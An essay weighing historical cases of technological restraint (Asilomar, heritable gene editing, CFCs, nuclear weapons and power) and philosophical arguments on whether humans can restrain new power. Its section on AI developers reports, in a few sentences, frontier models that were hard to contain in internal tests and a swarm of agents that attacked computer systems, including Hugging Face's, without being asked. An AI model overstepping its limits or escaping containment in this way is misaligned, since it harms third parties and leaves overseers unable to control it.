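In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might spread cancer, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten others asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. As far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work with safety measures matched to the risk.

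The researchers who paused their work risked letting a rival publish first. But the pause was short, few laboratories could do the work, and the participants knew one another. The American government's funding agency soon turned the recommendations into rules for anyone it funded, then relaxed those rules over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear. Asilomar therefore shows that competitors can agree to delay a dangerous experiment, but it never required them to give one up.

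Heritable gene editing is a longer test of restraint. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none explicitly allowed it. By the end of 2025, nobody had publicly reported another such birth except that of a third child from He's experiment.

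Most parents who carry a genetic disease have an alternative to embryo editing, because clinics can already test embryos and choose one without the disease. The temptation to edit will grow if editing becomes safe and people want it for more than avoiding rare diseases. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were working towards embryo editing. Since 2015 Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications for trials, but the ban is a clause that Congress must renew with each budget.

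The most recent call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and asked others not to create them. Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells. They think it will be at least a decade before anyone can make mirror bacteria. Chemists can already make single mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell. The scientists have so far made a sincere but small sacrifice by giving up a research goal and some funding.

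### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that they would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. The manufacturers resisted. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls.

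DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them and was well placed to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the switch. The agreement survived at least one serious breach. From about 2013, air-monitoring stations detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and the emissions fell again within a few years. Scientists could detect the breach without inspecting factories because the atmosphere mixes everyone's emissions and they can sample it anywhere.

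### Technologies that society left alone

AI Impacts has studied three cases in which the potential gains were far larger. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many more that the project has not yet investigated, including CFCs, gene editing and weapons of mass destruction.

Geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. No country has deployed it, and climate scientists and activists have stopped even small experiments. Opponents say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but that is partly because they have prevented the research.

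Several countries have rejected or restricted nuclear power, sometimes losing tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, with most of the deaths caused by air pollution from other fuels. Italy banned nuclear power outright. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to test the vaccine, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But no one ran such a trial for Covid-19 until several vaccines had won approval by the usual route.

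Jeffrey Heninger and his colleagues at AI Impacts conclude that social norms held people back most strongly where enforceable rules supported them. They also note that regulators and ethics boards have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but hardly notice when they block something good. Norms also vary by country, so France builds reactors that Italy forbids. Scientists have unusual influence early on, and a norm against research can give way quickly. After a single editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

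These cases are weaker evidence of self-restraint than the sums involved make them seem. AI Impacts's main doubt is whether anyone in particular could have collected the gains. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everybody a little, and Pfizer would not have sold many more doses by finishing a month earlier. Many people were also restraining others, which is easier than restraining oneself. Regulators and the medical profession would have opposed a drug company that broke the rules.

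### AI developers

AI companies can collect much of the value of what they build, so their restraint is a harder test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be safely released. Her more than two dozen sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

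So far AI companies have mainly given up time. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) urged the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic's employees have.

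The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, and used the time partly to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

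The 14-day wait sets the company back much less, because its previous model can keep helping in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He supposes that dangerous abilities might be six model generations away, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks in total.

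In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He writes that stopping might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes careful developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The promise to stop may well be sincere, but almost everyone in Bendahan's experiment also said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take the followers' money.

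The developers have asked for outside limits. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has promised to work for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). If he is right, each company would like the others to slow down too, which is the collective-action problem again.

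Governments have given the developers little of what they asked for. In September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

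The Paris Call of 9 November goes further on paper. In its text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons is one of the few things both leading AI powers have renounced. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep that decision, which neither had wanted to give up.

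AI Impacts gives reasons to expect less restraint with AI than with reactors or vaccines. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. A ban on nuclear power is also useful even if some countries ignore it, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

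### What the successes have in common

| Case | Gain to forgo | Who held back | What held them back | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in war | Sometimes real, often modest | Every nuclear power since 1945 | Retaliation, taboo, allies, poor targets | Yes, with near-launches |
| Building the bomb | Security, prestige | Most states able to build it | Alliances, inspections, pressure, force | Mostly; nine states have it |
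| Poison gas | Large only against unprotected people | European armies, 1939–45; most states since | Retaliation, masks, later inspections | Partly; Syria broke the ban |
| Germ weapons | Small for a nuclear power | The United States from 1969; most others | Low value, treaty | The Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Being first | A few laboratories | Colleagues, then funders | It was a short pause |
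| CFCs | Modest profits | Nearly all producers | Treaty, trade rules, substitutes | Yes, after one serious breach |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Nearly all scientists | Law, condemnation, embryo testing | One known breach by 2025 |
| Mirror bacteria | Small so far | Leading researchers | Fear of catastrophe | Too early to tell |
| Geoengineering | Very large but shared | States and scientists | Norms, activists | So far, but research has grown |
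| Nuclear power | Large but shared | Some countries | Voters, regulation | Varies by country |
| Challenge trials | Large but shared | Drug companies, ethics boards | Medical ethics, regulators | Loosened somewhat in the pandemic |
| Frontier AI | Very large, and companies can collect it | A few companies, partly | Staff, accidents, reputation | Weeks or months so far |

Restraint has succeeded most clearly where few actors were involved, outsiders could see breaches, the technology offered small gains, and good substitutes existed. The control of CFCs met all four conditions. Few states own nuclear weapons, nobody could hide their use, and strong conventional forces often serve as a substitute. Germ weapons offered small gains, but breaches were hard to see, which allowed the Soviet Union to violate the ban in secret.

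The list cannot show how often people resist such temptations, because AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming and asking around for examples of restraint. A technology that everyone adopted at once would not come up. Restraint may also be why some of the gains were small. When regulation and protest slowed reactor construction from about 1970, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make reactors cheaper, so nuclear power stayed expensive and became easier to refuse.

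## Whether it follows that new power will not be restrained

Most of the dangerous technologies that people have left alone were expensive, hard to hide or not very profitable. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu expect later technologies to be easier to misuse, and they make the fullest argument that unchanged human nature will then lead to disaster.

### Why Persson and Savulescu expect ruin

Persson and Savulescu begin their argument with the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, they point out that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while few will ever have the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed and stands only if nearly every card stays in place.

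The philosopher John Harris, who supports other kinds of human enhancement, called this claim absurd and argued that a vaccine can save as many lives as a disease would have taken. Persson and Savulescu replied that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year worldwide programme, while releasing the virus at major airports would start an epidemic much faster.

In their view, technology increases the power to harm more than the power to help. A nuclear war might permanently end worthwhile life on Earth, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will last forever.

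Savulescu and Persson also argue that human moral feelings suit groups of no more than about 150 people. In *Unfit for the future* (2012), they describe several biases. People feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and less responsible when many others contribute to it. They also care most about the near future and the people close to them. These feelings worked well when anyone who did harm could see the victim, but they work badly for climate change, where each person's contribution is imperceptible and many of the victims are not yet born.

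Voters share these biases. According to the jury theorem, if each of many independent voters is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is almost certain to be right. Savulescu and Persson point out that the theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has a 49 per cent chance of choosing the better climate policy, there is about a 26 per cent chance that a majority of 1,001 voters will choose it, and only about a 2 per cent chance that a majority of 10,001 will.

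They conclude that moral education alone is unlikely to be enough, so they want research into biomedical moral enhancement. They do not promise that it will work and concede that there may be no realistic solution.

The argument does not require many people to be malicious. William MacAskill argued for optimism on the grounds that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu accept this but reply that people also do harm by mistake, or as a side effect of helping themselves and those close to them. If harm is easier to do, these mistakes and side effects will tend to make things worse.

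But disaster is not likely just because harm is easy to do. There are more than a billion cars in the world, and hardly any drivers steer into a crowd on purpose. When a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in July 2016, he killed 86 people, which was terrible but did not threaten France's survival. The argument depends on weapons so destructive that one failure of restraint is too many, and on how many people can get them.

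The climate example also depends on the assumption that effective policies require sacrifice. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, which made it cheaper to cut emissions without anyone becoming more altruistic. Cheaper panels have not solved the problem, since emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025.

### Whether moral psychology can change

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), agree that human morality evolved in small groups but deny that this makes it rigid. They compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour of certain water fleas, which grow it only if they detect chemical signs of predators. In their account, people who grow up with signs of danger, such as infectious disease, scarcity or propaganda about an enemy, develop a morality that excludes outsiders. In safer conditions, people can learn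 to extend moral concern much further.

As evidence, they cite the abolition of slavery, the growth of human rights, and limits on animal experiments, which all imposed real burdens. They think courts, markets, democracy and public health have done more for moral progress than preaching. They therefore expect more from better institutions than from drugs meant to make people more moral, and note that the hormone oxytocin can make people more generous to their own group but not to outsiders. A worldwide programme of moral enhancement would also need political cooperation that its supporters think culture cannot produce.

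Persson and Savulescu, in *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* (2017), had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They pointed out that people favour their children and discount the distant future even when nothing threatens them, and that competition continues in rich societies because the greatest power and the highest status are always scarce. They also thought Buchanan and Powell had mistaken official declarations for changed motives. Few rich countries, for example, have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

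Persson and Savulescu replied to Buchanan and Powell's book in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019). They think hostility to outsiders is more like a capacity that lies dormant in safe conditions and can return when a threat appears than like a water flea's armour, which stays once grown even if the water becomes safe. They also deny that their proposal for moral enhancement is inconsistent. People who know they will be tempted later can take precautions while they are calm, so they may be moral enough to accept an enhancement even if they are not moral enough to do without it.

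The two replies are hard to reconcile. In 2017 Persson and Savulescu accused their critics of greatly underestimating how much of morality is hard-wired, and in 2019 they said that moral attitudes were more open to reasoning than their critics believed. Both can be true if people will always favour their families but can learn to care much more about strangers than they do now.

Buchanan and Powell have the better case on whether morality can improve. But if moral concern widens only in safe and prosperous conditions, it may narrow again when those conditions end, and Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that moral progress is fragile. Their theory therefore gives reason for hope, but it does not show that restraint will be reliable.

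In *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress* (2020), the philosopher Joao Fabiano argues that even if democracies are more peaceful, one rogue state with a powerful enough weapon could cause a catastrophe, and that spreading democracy can be expensive and deadly. The Iraq War cost more than a trillion dollars and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Fabiano recommends pursuing both technological moral enhancement and traditional moral progress.

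Enhancement has a similar weakness, since the people who most need it may refuse it. Persson and Savulescu admit that morally imperfect people would have to develop and apply it, and have no satisfactory solution. Sparrow (2014), in *Better living through chemistry*, thinks any technology for shaping people's behaviour is much more likely to be used for ill than for good.

### Why war comes and goes

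The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz raised a more basic objection in *Man, the State and War* (1959). If human nature is constant, it cannot by itself explain why the great powers of Europe were at peace in 1910 and at war in 1914.

Waltz sorted the causes of war into human nature, the internal organisation of states, and international anarchy, which is the lack of any authority above states that can enforce their agreements. He thought anarchy allows wars to happen, while particular leaders and governments start them. Anarchy is nearly as constant as human nature, so neither can explain when wars happen, and Waltz did not claim that anarchy could.

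Waltz's objection is weaker against step 4, the prediction that people will not reliably restrain their use of new power, because that prediction is not about when restraint will fail. If a building always contains oxygen and fuel, and people keep striking matches in it, it will probably burn eventually. The objection matters more for prevention, because people don't normally prevent fires by removing the oxygen from buildings. If human nature is as hard to change, it makes sense to work on the other causes first.

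### An arms race between decent governments

Suppose two governments can each build a new weapon, and both would prefer that nobody had it. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, on an arbitrary scale. The rival's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This government holds back | 10 | s |
| This government builds | 8 | 5 |

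Neither government wants to dominate the other, since each values mutual restraint (10) more than having the weapon alone (8). The letter s stands for how bad it is to be the only one without the weapon. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it does better by holding back only when

q > (5 − s)/(7 − s)

If s is 0, each government will hold back only if it is more than 71 per cent confident that the other will too. If being left without the weapon would be disastrous, with s at −20, each needs to be more than 93 per cent confident. When one government in ten is aggressive and will always build, a decent government that cannot tell which kind it faces can be at most 90 per cent confident. That is too low when s is −20, so it builds too. Two decent governments may then race each other because neither can rule out that the other is aggressive.

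In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called this kind of problem the security dilemma. Inspections can ease it if they give a government enough warning to catch up, because being left without the weapon is then less dangerous. With s at 4, each government needs to be only a little over 33 per cent confident that the other will hold back, so the two decent governments can hold back even though one government in ten is still aggressive.

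Persson and Savulescu could reply that evolved dispositions affect these numbers. Distrust of outsiders lowers q, and loyalty makes the defeat of one's own side seem worse. That is plausible, but impartial governments could also end up in a race if each sincerely believed that the other's victory would be worse for everyone.

### How reliability depends on other actors

If ten independent actors each have a 99 per cent chance of holding back in any year, the chance that all of them hold back for fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten hold back for a century, each actor's yearly chance of failing would have to be about one in 9,500.

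Real actors affect one another. Suppose each still has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, but they always fail in the same years, perhaps because the same crises tempt them all. The chance of fifty years without a failure then rises to about 61 per cent, because the failures fall in fewer years. If no two ever fail in the same year, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, only slightly lower than if their failures were independent. Independence is therefore close to the worst case, as long as each actor's chance of failing stays the same.

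But dependence can also change that chance. Deterrence lowers it when each side expects retaliation. The chance may rise when each side fears the other will strike first, because a government that would not otherwise attack may do so if it believes an attack is coming.

Restraint in one year can also make restraint more likely in the next, as Nina Tannenwald's account of the nuclear taboo suggests. Suppose the combined yearly risk of a failure of restraint by any actor starts at 1 per cent. If it stays there, the chance of avoiding a failure for 500 years is under 1 per cent. If it halves every 25 years, the chance of never having a failure is about 69 per cent. Reliable restraint over very long periods therefore requires the risk to keep falling.

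### When many people have the power

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about technologies that would give destructive power to far more than ten actors. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he attributes this to luck rather than wisdom.

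Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Scientists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make because of physics rather than any human choice.

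Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes the way it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He says that today states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them the "apocalyptic residual". He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

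The number of people with access to a weapon can matter more than their average character. Suppose ten officials control it and each has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing it over some period. The chance that at least one misuses it is about 0.1 per cent. If a million people have it and each is a hundred times less likely to misuse it, the chance is about 63 per cent.

Moral enhancement might greatly reduce the risk in this case. If the tendency to misuse the weapon follows a bell curve, and only the most extreme one in a million people would misuse it, making everybody one standard deviation more decent would cut that share to about one in 230 million. In a population of a million, the chance that anyone would misuse the weapon would fall from 63 per cent to under half a per cent. But the people who would have misused it may be the least likely to accept the treatment, or may not respond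 to it. If they refused it, treating everyone else would not reduce the risk.

Persson and Savulescu would also give up privacy to stop terrorists from using weapons of mass destruction. Kaj Sotala objects in his *Book review* of *Unfit for the Future* that they dismiss the moral right to privacy in four pages. Sotala adds that people under constant observation might suffer for harmless differences and learn to hide them.

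Good motives do not remove the risk that comes from many people having the same power. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can take an action that affects them all. Someone in the group will probably overestimate how good the action is, so it will happen more often than it should.

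Suppose publishing a discovery would do one unit of net harm. Each scientist who knows about it estimates the effect with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit, and publishes if the estimate shows a net benefit. The chance that the discovery is published is 16 per cent if one scientist knows about it and 82 per cent if ten do, even though all of them mean well.

If three scientists had to agree before anyone could publish, the chance of publication would fall to 0.4 per cent. Some military procedures likewise require two officers to act together to launch a missile. But such rules also block useful actions. If publishing would do one unit of good, a single scientist would publish 84 per cent of the time, but three who had to agree would publish only 60 per cent.

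*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical post, points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity, under which people would defer more to the group. People who acted alone have often brought progress. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but a weaker one for actions that could kill millions, because nobody can undo the deaths.

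### What survival so far proves

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. A simple way to turn this record into a forecast is to assume that the chance of a year without nuclear use is always the same, and that before seeing the record every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Call the chance θ. The probability of n years in a row without nuclear use is then the average of θⁿ over that range, which is 1/(n + 1). For 81 years it is 1/82, and for 181 years it is 1/182. The probability of another hundred years, given the first 81, is therefore

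(1/182) ÷ (1/82) = 82/182, or about 45 per cent

The same method gives a risk of one in 83 for the next year.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The method starts by assuming that a 50 per cent annual risk of nuclear war is as likely as a 1 per cent risk, which is hard to defend. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to very low and very high risks, and raises the 45 per cent figure to about 67 per cent. Counting 1945 as a year in which restraint failed lowers it to about 20 per cent. The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful, since only one country had the bomb in 1945 and nine have it today.

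Survivorship is a further problem, because people can only look back on a history that left somebody alive. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting bias the "anthropic shadow". Suppose that out of 200 planets like Earth, 100 suffer some catastrophe, and only 10 of those have observers afterwards. Observers then exist on 110 planets, and only 10 of these, or 9 per cent, have had the catastrophe. Observers who estimated the risk from their own planets' histories would put it far below the true 50 per cent.

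People disagree about how much survivors can infer from their own survival. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but it would still be strange for him to think nothing of it. He has good reason to suspect that the marksmen never meant to hit him. By the same reasoning, survival may be evidence that the risk was low.

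The bias is also much smaller for nuclear use than for catastrophes that would kill everyone or nearly everyone. If a government had used a single nuclear weapon against an enemy army in 1970, nearly everyone would have survived to record it, so the absence of such attacks is evidence of restraint. A full-scale nuclear war would probably have left survivors too, though far fewer.

We can also learn little from the nuclear record about a weapon that a million people could make. That record comes from a few governments that needed large factories, had cities to lose and knew that others were watching them.

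### Which premise carries the weight

Restraint of new power could be unreliable even without Stone Age drives. If nobody craved status or favoured their own group, governments could still race because they did not trust each other, and well-meaning scientists could still publish something disastrous. Those drives are also not enough on their own to make restraint unreliable, since the same people may build a weapon or hold back depending on whether inspectors give them enough warning.

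Restraint depends mostly on incentives when only governments or large companies can build a weapon, because a few actors can watch one another and make agreements. If almost anyone could make the weapon, restraint would depend mostly on the number of actors, because better incentives would restrain most people but might not restrain someone who is willing to die. A varied population is enough to produce such people, whether or not human nature has changed since prehistory.

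Unchanged drives matter more when societies try to limit how many people could destroy civilisation, because doing so might make everyone depend more on the self-restraint of a few. Bostrom argues that a world vulnerable to easily made weapons would need much stronger policing and global governance, which would put great power in the hands of whoever ran them. Bendahan's experiment suggests that even people who score high for honesty may abuse power.
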